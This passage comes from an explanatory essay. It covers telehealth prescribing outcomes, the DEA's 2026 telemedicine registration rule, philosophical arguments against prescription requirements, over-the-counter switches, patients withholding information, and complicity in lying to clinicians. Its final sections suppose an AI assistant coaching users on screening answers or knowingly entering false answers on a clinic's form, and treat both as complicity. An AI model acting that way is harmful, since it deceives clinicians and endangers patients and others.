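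The researchers also found no difference in safety or effectiveness between patients who had spoken to a clinician by video and those who had only exchanged written messages. Clinics relied largely on patients' own reports of their medical history and the date of their last period, and sent patients with warning signs for an ultrasound. The results could omit patients who had problems and never told the clinic, but serious complications would have to be many times more common than recorded to change the overall conclusion.

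Buprenorphine is the most surprising success because it is itself an opioid and a controlled drug. It relieves withdrawal and craving, and its effect on breathing levels off at higher doses, so a fatal overdose is less likely than with heroin or fentanyl. Jones, Shoff and colleagues (2022) studied people with opioid addiction in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Those who received telehealth for their addiction during the pandemic were more likely to stay on treatment, and their odds of needing medical care for an overdose were about a third lower.

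Patients who managed to use telehealth may have been more stable to begin with, so telehealth probably doesn't explain all of their better outcomes. The main fear was that easier prescribing would lead to diversion and more deaths. Tanz, Jones and colleagues (2023) found buprenorphine in about 2% of American overdose deaths between July 2019 and June 2021, and its share did not rise after the rules loosened. Because buprenorphine keeps people away from fentanyl, a long wait for an appointment can be more dangerous than a prescription given too readily.

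### What separates good results from bad

Payment per prescription is the clearest warning sign, but it can't be the whole explanation. Online contraceptive companies also earn money when they prescribe, yet they turned down nearly all the patients who would have been at risk. A company that profits from prescriptions may still let its doctors refuse them. At Done, clinicians earned more for each refill they signed and risked their jobs if they refused. The ratings studies show a weaker pressure to prescribe, and suggest that a company can reduce it by training doctors to explain a refusal.

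How much an online service relied on the patient's own account was a poor predictor of how well it worked. The contraceptive and abortion services relied on it heavily, while the testosterone clinics had blood tests and ignored them. Self-report works well when the patient and the prescriber want the same thing. A woman filling in a contraceptive questionnaire has good reason to report her blood pressure, because the question protects her. Someone who wants stimulants for exams or a weight-loss drug for a wedding may see the screening questions as an obstacle and be less likely to answer truthfully. Antibiotics fall in between, because the patient wants to recover but may overestimate what the drug can do.

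Follow-up matters most when treatment continues for a long time or can go wrong later. A medical abortion is over within days, and the patient usually notices if something is wrong. Stimulants can worsen psychosis or bipolar disorder after months of use, and families may notice before the patient does, which is why Done's habit of ignoring them was dangerous. Renewing a prescription without an appointment can be reasonable, and some AI systems now do it for routine medicines, but somebody has to check periodically that the patient is still well and still needs the drug.

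How much harm a mistaken prescription does depends on the drug's risks. If a service wrongly approves one contraceptive request in fifteen, a few women face a higher risk of a blood clot. The same error rate for stimulants would also give people pills they could sell or share. A single mistaken antibiotic prescription does little harm, but online companies can repeat the mistake across thousands of appointments. Delaying care also causes harm, which is greatest for abortion and opioid addiction and small for a cold.

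An assistant can use these comparisons when a user asks where to get a medicine online. A good service asks about other conditions and medicines, sometimes refuses to prescribe, lets the patient contact a clinician afterwards, and is willing to inform the patient's own doctor. Promising a particular drug before asking any questions is a bad sign, even if the service's prescribers are licensed.

### The current American rules on controlled drugs

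The requirement for an in-person examination comes from the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. Haight had bought it from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The Act allows exceptions for telemedicine, including one for specially registered clinicians, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did not set up that registration for 18 years. It relaxed the rules in 2020 and then extended the relaxation four times. The last extension runs until December 31, 2026 (American Society of Addiction Medicine, 2025).

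DEA's permanent rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), takes effect the next day. It lets registered clinicians prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never met in person. American law sorts these drugs into numbered schedules, and Schedule II has the strictest controls of those that doctors can prescribe.

| Registration | Drugs covered | Who can apply |
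|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine Prescribing | Schedules III to V, such as testosterone, buprenorphine, anti-anxiety drugs like Xanax and many sleeping pills | Most eligible prescribers |
| Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing | Schedules II to V, which adds stimulants and strong opioids | Specialists in psychiatry, paediatrics, neurology, oncology, hospice, palliative or long-term care |

*Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) explains that psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants can also qualify for the advanced registration if they hold a certificate in the specialty or have an agreement with a registered physician. Clinicians need a further $55 DEA registration for each state where they treat patients, and state laws still apply. Clinicians who have already examined the patient in person don't need any of these registrations.

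The change will be gradual. The DEA expects to open applications by June 15, 2027, and temporary authority to prescribe continues until August 15. Clinicians who apply by that date can keep prescribing while they wait for a decision. Pharmacies must start reporting these prescriptions in 2028, but clinicians don't have to until 2032.

The rules are still looser for opioid addiction treatment. The American Hospital Association (AHA) describes a separate rule from January 2025 that allows an initial supply of up to six months of buprenorphine after a remote appointment, and DEA (2026) confirms that patients can still get this treatment by telephone. Telephone access fits the evidence, since patients without a good internet connection may be among those most at risk.

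The final rule is looser than the DEA's original proposal, which would have required prescribers of Schedule II drugs to be in the same state as the patient and to issue no more than half of those prescriptions remotely. The American Psychiatric Association had warned that the cap could seriously disrupt care (Psychiatric News, 2026, *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently*). Telehealth lobbyists still object that parts of the final rule could restrict access (Vaidya, 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*).

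Patients in remote areas had the most to lose if the relaxed rules had simply ended. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), Las Vegas psychiatrist Sid Khurana said a patient in rural Nevada might have faced a six-hour drive to continue treatment. Some people already hesitant about mental health care would have given up.

The DEA also dropped a proposal to register telemedicine companies. The new scheme therefore registers individual clinicians, although at Done the executives set the pay, limited the appointments and designed the automatic refills. Prosecutors can still pursue a company afterward, as they did with Done, but that took years, and millions of pills were prescribed in the meantime.

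The main new check on patients is a search of prescription monitoring programmes, the state databases that record who has received controlled drugs. The prescriber must search the databases of the patient's state, the prescriber's own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where the patient seems likely to fill the prescription. This can reveal a patient who is getting the same drug from several doctors or hiding an existing prescription. It can't detect a first-time patient who invents symptoms, so the decision about the student in case B will still depend on a specialist's judgement of what the student says.

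## Should adults need a doctor's permission to get a medicine?

Adults probably shouldn't need a doctor's permission to get many medicines. An adult who understands the risks has a strong claim to take a drug that endangers nobody else, and governments have already made some such drugs available without a doctor. The claim is weaker for drugs that cause dependence or that most people can't safely choose for themselves. It is weakest for antibiotics, and even the philosopher best known for opposing prescription requirements accepts that governments may restrict them. But the gatekeeper doesn't always have to be a doctor. England lets pharmacists supply antibiotics for some common infections, and American rules now allow a questionnaire to replace the prescriber for some other drugs.

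### The argument from informed consent

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan has made the fullest case against prescription requirements, first in a 2012 article and then in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. She starts from informed consent, the principle that a doctor may treat a competent adult only if the patient understands the treatment and freely agrees to it.

In *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, Roberts (2020) retells the example of Frida and Karl, who both have diabetes. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she would rather try diet and exercise, and the doctor must respect her decision even if it puts her health at risk. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise. Karl doesn't expect to keep them up and wants insulin instead, but no pharmacist will supply it without a prescription. Both have gone against medical advice in a choice about their own body, but only Frida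 can act on her choice.

Flanigan thinks the usual reasons for respecting Frida's refusal support Karl's choice equally well. One is that patients do better overall when doctors can't override them, partly because they trust their doctors more and tell them more. Another is that a doctor is an expert on health but not on the rest of the patient's life. Surgeons already accept this when they perform cosmetic operations, which have medical risks but no medical benefit. She thinks the strongest reason is that people have authority over their own bodies, even when they choose badly.

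She also doubts that prescription requirements make people safer. The United States introduced them around 1940, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that deaths from poisoning did not fall afterwards. He also found that among middle-income countries, poisoning deaths were 50% to 100% higher where governments enforced the requirement. One possible explanation is that patients take more risks with a drug once a doctor has endorsed it. But these data end in 1980, and the countries differed in many other ways, perhaps including how carefully they recorded causes of death. The findings give reason to doubt that prescription rules prevent many poisonings, but they don't show that the rules cause them.

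Flanigan would keep some safeguards for buyers. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still test medicines and publish the results, but could no longer forbid a sale. Pharmacists would keep dangerous drugs behind the counter and check that each buyer was capable of making the decision. They could turn away someone who was confused, but not someone who understood the risks and was making a foolish choice.

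### Does a right to refuse include a right to choose?

The obvious objection is that refusing a treatment is different from choosing one. A right to refuse surgery is a right to be left alone, and it doesn't oblige any surgeon to operate.

Flanigan replies that informed consent already covers more than being left alone, because a doctor who hides a diagnosis violates it without touching the patient. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a recorded interview about the book, she adds that limits on access are coercive too. Karl wants the state to stop preventing a pharmacy from selling him insulin. He isn't asking anyone to make it for him or pay for it.

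This is a good answer where a pharmacy is willing to sell. It doesn't give a patient any claim to a health service's money or a specialist's time, so it is a weak argument against gatekeepers whose purpose is to ration them. In the 2012 article, Flanigan goes further and would legally require doctors and pharmacists to give everyone access to whatever treatments they provide. That requirement is harder to derive from a right not to be interfered with.

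Informed consent also coexists with many rules that protect people from their own choices. An ethics committee can stop a willing volunteer from joining a dangerous and pointless experiment, and most people who believe in informed consent also accept seat belt laws. So Karl's case doesn't prove that every prescription requirement is wrong, though it does suggest that the government should have to justify each one.

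*FDA-approved drugs should be over-the-counter by default* (Kilbride, Joffe and Fernandez Lynch, 2022) takes roughly this position. It points out that the FDA assumes a new drug needs a clinician's supervision until a company proves otherwise, and argues that the agency should instead have to show why a prescription is necessary. Its candidates for over-the-counter sale include contraceptive pills, asthma inhalers, adrenaline injectors for severe allergies, and statins, which lower cholesterol.

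They would keep the requirement for antibiotics, for drugs that are addictive or alter a person's mental state, and for drugs that many people would struggle to use safely on their own. They admit that the requirement for this last group of drugs would also apply to some people who could have used them safely without a doctor.

### What a buyer may not know

Flanigan relies on manufacturers and regulators to publish the risks of each drug. Roberts, who is sympathetic to her view, doubts that this is enough to make a buyer's choice informed. He imagines a hiker about to cross a bridge that inspectors have listed as unsafe on a website the hiker has never visited. Flanigan agrees that a bystander may stop the hiker to explain the danger. But she would let pharmacy customers decline an explanation of a drug's risks, and those who decline may not realise how much they don't know.

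Buyers can understand a drug perfectly and still not know whether they have the illness it treats. Some drugs also need continuing supervision. Paul Beninger, a retired professor of public health, told Scientific American in *What if most medications were sold over the counter?* that certain heart and lung drugs have only a small gap between a dose that works and a dose that is toxic. Somebody has to adjust the dose carefully and watch for problems.

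Patients' lack of knowledge is a good reason to require a prescription when safe use depends on an examination, a blood test or a difficult diagnosis. In other cases it is only a reason to require advice. An AI assistant that explains side effects and interactions well makes prescription requirements harder to defend for simpler drugs, but it can't measure someone's blood pressure.

### Drugs that make it hard to stop

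Dependence raises a different problem, because a person who freely chooses an opioid today may be less able to choose freely in six months. Flanigan answers that we let people limit their own future choices in other ways, for example by refusing life-saving treatment. She also suggests that people who fear addiction could ask pharmacists not to sell them opioids. This might help people who already know they are vulnerable, but it would do little for someone who takes an opioid after an operation and doesn't expect trouble stopping.

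On Flanigan's view, the student in case B would not need a diagnosis to buy stimulants. She argues that a student under heavy pressure could benefit more from Adderall than a rich man with ADHD who has no deadlines. But this sounds like an argument for access to anything that helps people get ahead, which goes well beyond medicine. It also leaves out the student's classmates, who may feel they have to take the drug to keep up.

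### Why antibiotics are the hard case

An argument based on authority over one's own body can't settle what to do when a medicine puts other people at risk. Flanigan accepts this in her 2012 article, writing that governments may limit self-medication if free access to antibiotics would produce disastrous resistant infections, just as they may quarantine people with a contagious disease. Even a 2019 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most prescription requirements, calls requiring prescriptions for antibiotics a "minimally restrictive response" to resistance.

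*It Only Affects Me* (2022) argues that Flanigan's exception for antibiotics would also justify restricting other drugs. Governments could restrict varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, on the same grounds if it exposed other people to serious risks. The same reasoning would apply to alcohol, which is linked to aggression. Flanigan could accept these restrictions or give up the exception.

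It is probably better to accept that the exception extends to other drugs, and to weigh the harm to others against the burden each restriction places on the user. Under that test, antibiotics remain a strong case for restriction. Resistance kills over a million people a year, even though a single course does little damage, and a patient with ordinary sinusitis loses very little by going without. But a restriction passes the test only if it works. If doctors prescribe antibiotics to most people who ask, patients spend time and money on appointments and the restriction protects hardly anyone.

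In many poorer countries, people who can't reach a doctor depend on shops that sell antibiotics without a prescription. Asa Auta, a pharmacy lecturer quoted by the University of Lancashire, warns that people who buy antibiotics this way often take the wrong drug or dose, or stop too early. Taking the wrong drug is a serious problem, but stopping early may matter less for resistance than Auta suggests, since longer courses seem to select more for resistance in bacteria that aren't causing the infection. Strictly enforcing prescription rules would prevent some of this misuse, but it would also leave some people with dangerous infections untreated.

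### Antibiotics from a pharmacist

Pharmacists can recognise some simple infections from the symptoms. Switzerland has let pharmacists prescribe independently since 2019, with 105 medicines available for sixteen conditions, according to *Clinical relevance and implementation into daily practice of pharmacist-prescribed medication*.

Under England's Pharmacy First scheme, pharmacists have been able since January 2024 to supply prescription-only medicines for seven common conditions, including sore throat, sinusitis and urinary infections in women. Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First* reports more than 2.3 million consultations in the year to March 2025, nearly all face to face. Between 15% and 55% of these consultations, presumably depending on the condition, ended without an antimicrobial. A pharmacy trade body quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy First treatment options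 should be broadened to support antimicrobial stewardship* said that an average of 66% of patients got antibiotics.

It is unclear whether these antibiotics were additional or replaced ones that doctors would have prescribed. Pharmacy First accounted for 4% of the antibiotics prescribed in primary care in 2024, so even if every course was additional, total primary care use would have risen by only about 4%.

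Antibiotic use did increase, but mostly because private dispensing grew. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy First data included in AMR report for first time*, private dispensing more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. This pushed total primary care use up by almost 11%, even though prescribing by the National Health Service (NHS) fell by about 2%. UKHSA's *ESPAUR report 2024 to 2025 extended summary*, the government's annual review of antibiotic resistance, attributes part of a rise in one smaller category of community use to Pharmacy First and better record-keeping.

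Resistance to nitrofurantoin, the drug that pharmacists supply for urinary infections, barely changed between 2023 (2.1%) and 2024 (2.2%). This is mildly reassuring, but one year is too short to rule out a slow increase. Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care, told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that an early industry report had not shown how often pharmacists prescribe antibiotics compared with doctors. That comparison is essential. LSHTM's *Pharmacy First evaluation* describes an independent study designed to examine the scheme's effect on prescribing, hospital use and fairness of access.

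The rules pharmacists follow may matter more than the fact that they aren't doctors. *Point-of-care testing in community pharmacies to improve antimicrobial stewardship in respiratory infections*, a review, describes a comparison of two British pharmacy services for sore throat. Pharmacists supplied antibiotics in 72.7% of cases under Pharmacy First, which does not include a test for streptococcal bacteria, and in 29.9% under the service that did. Patients in the two services may not have been equally ill, but the gap is very large. It also fits the evidence that antibiotics help people who test positive much more.

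The traveller in Case A could use Pharmacy First in England, and should ask whether an antibiotic is likely to help, as they would with a doctor. The scheme may well not help the woman in Case D, because it covers uncomplicated urinary infections and pharmacists normally send women who get them repeatedly to a doctor. An assistant that recommended the scheme without mentioning this would waste her time, and might tempt her to hide her history.

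### Medicines that no longer need a prescription

The long US dispute over emergency contraception shows that a prescription requirement can outlast its medical justification. Emergency contraceptive pills prevent pregnancy after sex and work best when taken quickly, so waiting for an appointment makes them less effective. The Cato Institute blames Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama for blocking unrestricted access to the brand Plan B for a combined total of more than 12 years, for political reasons. In the later years, the restrictions applied only to younger buyers. Trials that gave women the pills in advance found no increase in unprotected sex, but also no clear fall in pregnancies.

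Naloxone has an even stronger case for open sale. It reverses an opioid overdose, it isn't addictive, and the person who needs it is usually unconscious. Yet the FDA didn't allow the nasal spray to be sold without a prescription until 2023. The Cato Institute's *FDA's Outdated Prescription Rules Are Failing Women, Opioid Users* explains that the agency could have acted alone but waited for the manufacturer, which had little reason to apply. Insurers rarely pay for nonprescription drugs, and they were paying more for naloxone than shoppers would. Meanwhile, most states had found ways around the rule, such as letting pharmacists supply naloxone under a general order that named no patient. In June, FDA (2026) announced the approval of another nonprescription spray.

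The daily contraceptive pill followed in July 2023, when the FDA approved the oestrogen-free Opill for sale without a prescription. Singer (2023), in *All Birth Control Pills, Not Just One, Should Be Over the Counter*, notes that its main drawback is that women must take it within the same three-hour window every day. If the woman in Case C lives in the United States, she could buy it while she waits for her appointment, but the assistant should warn her about the timing.

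Removing the prescription requirement may also help women stay on the pill. In *Hey FDA, Free the Birth Control Pill!*, Singer cites research from the Texas-Mexico border, where women can buy pills without a prescription on the Mexican side. The researchers concluded that more women would continue taking the pill if the requirement were removed, or if they were given more packs at a time. Singer is an advocate, and women who cross a border for their pills may be unusually determined. But the result is plausible, because women who have to renew a prescription can run out of pills before they do.

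Patients can end up paying more for a medicine when it no longer requires a prescription. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers* (2026) warns that insurance coverage typically stops when a drug becomes available over the counter. Gina Moore, a pharmacy law expert, gave Scientific American the example of a patient who used to pay $10 for a medicine and now has to pay $30. For someone on a low income, the higher price may be a bigger obstacle than the doctor's appointment was.

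### A questionnaire in place of a prescriber

Some drugs are safe for most people but need more explanation than a label can hold. *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), an FDA rule, allows companies to sell such a drug without a prescription if the buyer first completes an extra step, such as a questionnaire that checks whether the drug is suitable. To use this route, a company has to show that an ordinary label would not be enough.

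Officials quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, expect buyers to answer the questions in an app and then order from a secure website. Likely candidates include statins, blood pressure drugs, contraceptive pills and asthma inhalers. Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* reports that people in a study completed in 2024 used an online tool to judge correctly whether a statin suited them, and then took it safely. But by mid-2026 the FDA had not approved any product under the rule.

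A questionnaire like this depends on honest answers, and an assistant could easily tell buyers which answers would get them approved. A statin buyer who hides a liver problem mainly endangers themselves, so the assistant can help most by explaining why the question is there. The same system would work badly for antibiotics, because buyers would have less reason to answer truthfully when part of the harm from a wrong answer falls on other people.

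American policy may now change more slowly. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said that "everything should be over the counter" except drugs that are unsafe or addictive or that need monitoring. Moore called this an overstatement and pointed out that "unsafe" is hard to define. Makary resigned in May. *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner as Diamantas Exits* (Halpern, 2026) reports that pharmacists are watching for a slowdown in nonprescription rules under the acting leaders who followed him. According to RAPS, the agency has also asked for comments on letting companies other than a drug's original manufacturer apply to sell it without a prescription. That could prevent a repeat of the delay over naloxone.

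Clinics can also make access easier without a change in the law. Transgender adults who wanted hormone therapy traditionally needed a letter from a mental health professional. Some American clinics now use an informed consent model instead. A clinician explains the effects and risks, confirms that the patient understands them, and prescribes without the letter. This resembles Flanigan's proposal, except that the clinician can still refuse on medical grounds. Patients also have one less reason to rehearse a story, because they no longer have to convince an assessor that their feelings fit a standard account.

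### When the gatekeeper is wrong

The case for prescription requirements depends on gatekeepers usually deciding better than patients would. Gatekeepers often wrongly approve or refuse medicines. The wrongful refusals are harder to count, because an unneeded prescription leaves a record that researchers can study, while a patient who gives up after months of waiting may leave none.

The experiments with actors offer some of the best evidence, because the researchers knew what treatment each patient needed. Actors who didn't ask for treatment often left without the one they needed, both in the United States, where they described major depression, and in India, where they described a child with diarrhoea. Providers failed to offer the treatment rather than refusing it, but a real patient would still have gone without it.

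Doctors also treat some groups worse than others. American studies have repeatedly found that Black patients are less likely than white patients to get painkillers for similar injuries. A patient who suspects they will be undertreated may feel pressure to exaggerate their pain, and may then look like a drug-seeker. Women with endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, commonly wait years for a diagnosis, partly because doctors mistake severe period pain for ordinary discomfort. The woman in case D may be having a similar experience.

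Other patients never reach a gatekeeper. In England, adults have waited years for a first appointment at an NHS gender clinic. The American surveys found that some people turn to a chatbot because they can't reach or afford a provider. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a medical journal commentary that treats growing chatbot use as a sign of poor access to care, not just of a liking for the technology. The surveys only partly support this, since more people said they just wanted to do their own research.

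Even if gatekeepers make many mistakes, patients might make more without them. Which of the two does better depends on the drug. People seem to be good at judging whether they should take a statin when they have an online tool to help. They are worse at judging whether they need antibiotics, because when a cold clears up after a course of tablets, the tablets seem to have cured it.

A user who has been wrongly refused a medicine often has honest options left, whether or not the refusal could excuse a lie. An assistant can check whether a pharmacist can supply the medicine, whether a similar product is on open sale, and how to get a second opinion. For the woman in case D, it can suggest taking copies of her past test results to the next clinician and asking for a new urine culture, which would give the clinician stronger evidence than her word.

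## Is it wrong to mislead a clinician, or to help someone do it?

Misleading a clinician is usually wrong, because safe treatment depends on true information and because other patients are also harmed when doctors stop believing what they hear. Some patients have had a good excuse. For decades, clinics turned away transgender patients who didn't tell the expected life story, and many learned to recite it. A traveller who wants an unneeded antibiotic has no such excuse. A helper who knowingly supplies a lie shares the blame for it, even if the patient could have found the words elsewhere. In the United States, lying to get a controlled drug is a federal crime, while the law on ordinary medicines is less clear.

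### How often patients hold things back

Most people have kept something from a clinician at some point. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) report a 2015 online survey of 4,510 American adults in two samples, one with an average age of 36 and the other limited to people aged 50 or over. They asked whether participants had ever avoided telling a provider any of seven things. In the younger sample, 81% said they had, as did 61% of the older sample.

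| What the patient avoided telling a provider | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Did not understand the instructions | 32% | 24% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| Did not take a medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| Did not exercise | 22% | 22% |
| Took a certain medicine | 15% | 10% |
| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 14% | 9% |

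These figures cover a whole lifetime of appointments, and much of the behaviour is hardly deception. Someone who nods at advice they disagree with isn't trying to change what the doctor prescribes. Hiding medicines is more worrying, but even then the motive was often shame. The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which participants gave 82% of the time in the younger sample and 64% in the older one. Many were also embarrassed or didn't want to hear how harmful a habit was. None of the 13 reasons that Levy and colleagues report was a wish to get a particular medicine, so we can't tell from the survey how many patients lie to get one.

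People in worse health were more likely to have held something back. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, a second analysis of the same two samples, covered dangers such as suicidal thoughts and abuse, and found that women and younger people were more likely to conceal them. The participants were volunteers from online panels and may not be typical, but their answers suggest that an assistant could often make patients more honest by helping them say true things they find hard to say.

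### What a false history does

Clinicians depend on patients for facts that no examination would reveal. Levy and colleagues point out that a clinician who doesn't know about one medicine may prescribe another that is unsafe to take with it. A missing fact can also mislead a clinician for weeks, as happened when the elderly man didn't mention his erectile dysfunction drug.

An invented symptom causes a different problem, because it points the doctor toward an illness the patient doesn't have. If a tired student convinces an assessor that they have ADHD, clinicians may not look for the depression or sleep disorder that is causing the tiredness. A student who hides a heart condition also takes a physical risk, since stimulants can raise heart rate and blood pressure.

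The false information then stays in the medical record, where the next clinician has no reason to doubt it. The patient can't easily correct it without admitting the lie. When participants in the survey held something back, about a third of the time one reason was that they didn't want it written down.

Lying to clinicians harms honest patients when it makes clinicians suspicious. According to one medical saying, a doctor should double the amount patients say they drink and halve the amount they say they exercise. A doctor who followed it would assume that a patient who truthfully reported five drinks a week was having ten. Some doctors in the sciatica experiment suspected drug-seeking just because the patient named oxycodone.

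This loss of trust harms people other than the person who lied, though a single lie adds very little to it, and a lie that nobody suspects adds nothing. An assistant could do more damage by giving thousands of people similar stories, because clinicians would probably notice the repetition and start to doubt the patients for whom the story was true.

### What patients owe their doctors

*Patient Responsibilities*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, calls on patients to be truthful and forthcoming and to provide as complete a medical history as they can. It also calls on them to use medical resources judiciously, avoid unreasonably endangering other people's health, and take no part in medical fraud. A patient who lies to get an unneeded antibiotic arguably fails in several of these duties.

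Physicians owe patients openness in return. Under the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), a doctor may not withhold medical information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient can't make an informed decision. The AMA's *Patient Rights* (2022) describes the patient-physician relationship as an alliance, to which patients contribute by seeking care and being candid.

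The AMA bases these duties on autonomy. Its original 1993 report, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Patient Responsibilities*, argued that people who control their own care also take on responsibilities. But the AMA is a doctors' association, and patients never agreed to its list, so the duty of candour needs an argument that doesn't depend on the AMA's authority.

The philosophers Heather Draper and Tom Sorell argued in *Patients' Responsibilities in Medical Ethics* (2002) that being ill and vulnerable doesn't release people from ordinary moral duties, including those that come with asking for advice. A patient who asks for a diagnosis but hides relevant information treats the clinician badly, much as a person who asks an accountant for help but hides half their income treats the accountant badly.

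Informed consent supports the same conclusion. If a doctor who hides a diagnosis takes a decision away from the patient, a patient who gives a false history does the same to the doctor, who will still be responsible if the prescription does harm.

The patient and doctor aren't in equal positions, however. The patient's body is at stake, and the doctor has the power to refuse. This is a good reason to allow patients more privacy than doctors, but patients can protect their privacy without lying. If a patient says "I'd rather not talk about that," the doctor knows that something is missing and can decide whether it is safe to go ahead.

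### Lying to get past an unjust requirement

The history of transgender medicine offers one of the best defences of lying to a gatekeeper. The legal activist Dean Spade tells part of it in "Mutilating Gender", an essay in Stryker and Whittle's *The Transgender Studies Reader* (2006). In 1958 a woman known as Agnes went to the University of California, Los Angeles, for genital surgery. The programme operated only on intersex patients, who are born with a mix of male and female physical traits. Agnes told the doctors that her female features had appeared by themselves at puberty, but she had been taking oestrogen since she was 12. They operated, and five years later she told them the truth.

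Clinics later began to treat people who weren't intersex, but a 1982 article by Dwight Billings and Thomas Urban, which Spade cites, found that the reputable ones accepted only textbook cases. They expected patients to have rejected the toys and clothes of their birth sex since early childhood, and to want to live as a conventional man or woman. Doctors rewarded compliant patients with surgery while "punishing honesty with an unfavorable evaluation". Patients therefore told one another what the clinics wanted to hear. Sandy Stone, a transgender theorist, described the same pattern in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1991), writing that candidates matched the leading textbook so well because they had read it too.

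Spade tried telling the truth. He wanted a male-looking chest, but at the time he didn't want hormones or a new first name, and he refused to present his childhood in the expected way. One counsellor decided in the first session that he wasn't transsexual. After a year of looking in Los Angeles, he still hadn't found affordable counselling that took his request seriously.

The patients who lied had a strong case. Playing with dolls as a child has nothing to do with whether surgery will be safe. If a clinician refused them, they could lose access to a treatment they felt they could not live without, and an honest patient had few other places to go. A false story about childhood also put nobody else in physical danger.

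Even so, the lies did harm. By the 1970s, doctors had realised that patients were deceiving them, and one expert complained that most of them knew the answers before hearing the questions. Some doctors responded with cruder tests. One surgeon told Billings and Urban that he bullied patients to see whether they cried or became aggressive, and based his diagnosis on the result. Counselling also lost much of its value, because patients couldn't safely mention their doubts to the person who decided whether they got surgery. At the support groups Spade attended, nobody treated therapy as a place to work things out.

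The stories also misled researchers. The psychologist Elsie Shore studied a patient who had decided against surgery days before the operation, and concluded that therapy to loosen rigid ideas about men and women might replace surgery for some people. Spade points out that the clinics had required patients to express those ideas. He also wondered whether lying would mean giving up on persuading doctors to accept a different kind of patient.

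Agnes's lie is harder to defend than the childhood stories, because it concerned her hormones. Her doctors diagnosed a condition she didn't have and operated partly to correct it. They were also studying intersex patients, and she gave them a false case.

### How far the excuse extends

A lie to a gatekeeper is easiest to excuse when the question has no bearing on safe treatment, a refusal would do serious harm, and the patient has no honest alternative. It is harder to excuse if any of these conditions is missing, and it may be inexcusable even when all three hold if it puts other people at serious risk.

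The traveller in Case A has no such excuse. The doctor's questions are about whether an antibiotic will help, and going without one would do the traveller little harm. The lie would also add to antimicrobial resistance.

In case B, the assessor has to ask about symptoms because there is little other evidence. A student with real difficulties may be tempted to exaggerate after months on a waiting list, and that is easier to forgive than inventing symptoms to get pills for exams. But exaggeration could still lead to the wrong diagnosis or the wrong dose, and people sell and share the drug.

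If the woman in Case C lied about her blood pressure to renew her contraceptive, she would mainly put herself at risk. That makes the lie less serious, but it would still be foolish, because she could get a reading at a pharmacy or use an oestrogen-free pill.

The woman in case D has the most sympathetic complaint, since her clinicians keep dismissing a problem that tests have confirmed. But if a clinician noticed her exaggerating, they would have a reason to ignore the test results too.

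Pain is the hardest case. If a doctor tends to discount what Black patients say about pain, a patient who exaggerates might give that doctor a more accurate impression than one who reports the pain exactly. This is a serious argument for exaggerating, but the patient can't know how much a particular doctor will discount. If the doctor believes the exaggerated account, the patient may get a dangerously high dose of an opioid. Describing what the pain prevents, such as sleeping or climbing stairs, gives a doubtful doctor something more specific to assess and doesn't carry that risk.

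Caution is also warranted in general because the person who decides that a requirement is unjust is usually the person who wants the medicine, and a justified refusal can feel as unfair as a wrongful one. Transgender patients had better grounds than one person's frustration, because many of them had faced the same criteria at different clinics and could compare their experiences.

### The person who helps

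A helper doesn't tell the lie, so their responsibility needs a separate account. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), one of the most detailed accounts, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, where the contribution has or could have a causal effect. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Forgiving a past wrong may not count as complicity, because it often has no causal effect.

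*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, sets out their view as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. It is a multiplier in both parts of the formula, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame. Shared purpose adds to the blame but isn't required for it, so a helper who doesn't care whether the lie succeeds can still be to blame. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula helps show how they affect one another.

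**Knowledge** is often the hardest part for an assistant to establish. "What should I tell the doctor?" could come from an honest patient or a dishonest one. An assistant bears little blame for helping a user who seems honest but turns out to be lying. It bears more if the user says the symptoms aren't real. Lepora and Goodin also hold people responsible for what they should have known, so an assistant is still to blame if it ignores an obvious sign of deception.

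How much an assistant contributes to a wrong depends partly on how central its help is and how close that help comes to the wrong itself. Explaining how doctors diagnose ADHD is a distant contribution, and the explanation has many honest uses. Writing a false history for a particular user to recite is much closer. An AI agent that knowingly enters false answers on a clinic's form is closer still, because it delivers the lie itself.

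The usual defence of a helper is that the user could have got the same help from a search engine or another chatbot. Lepora and Goodin distinguish help that was necessary for the wrong to happen from help that would have been necessary only in some circumstances. A back-up assassin who never fires is still complicit, because the first assassin might have missed. So replaceability reduces a helper's complicity but doesn't remove it.

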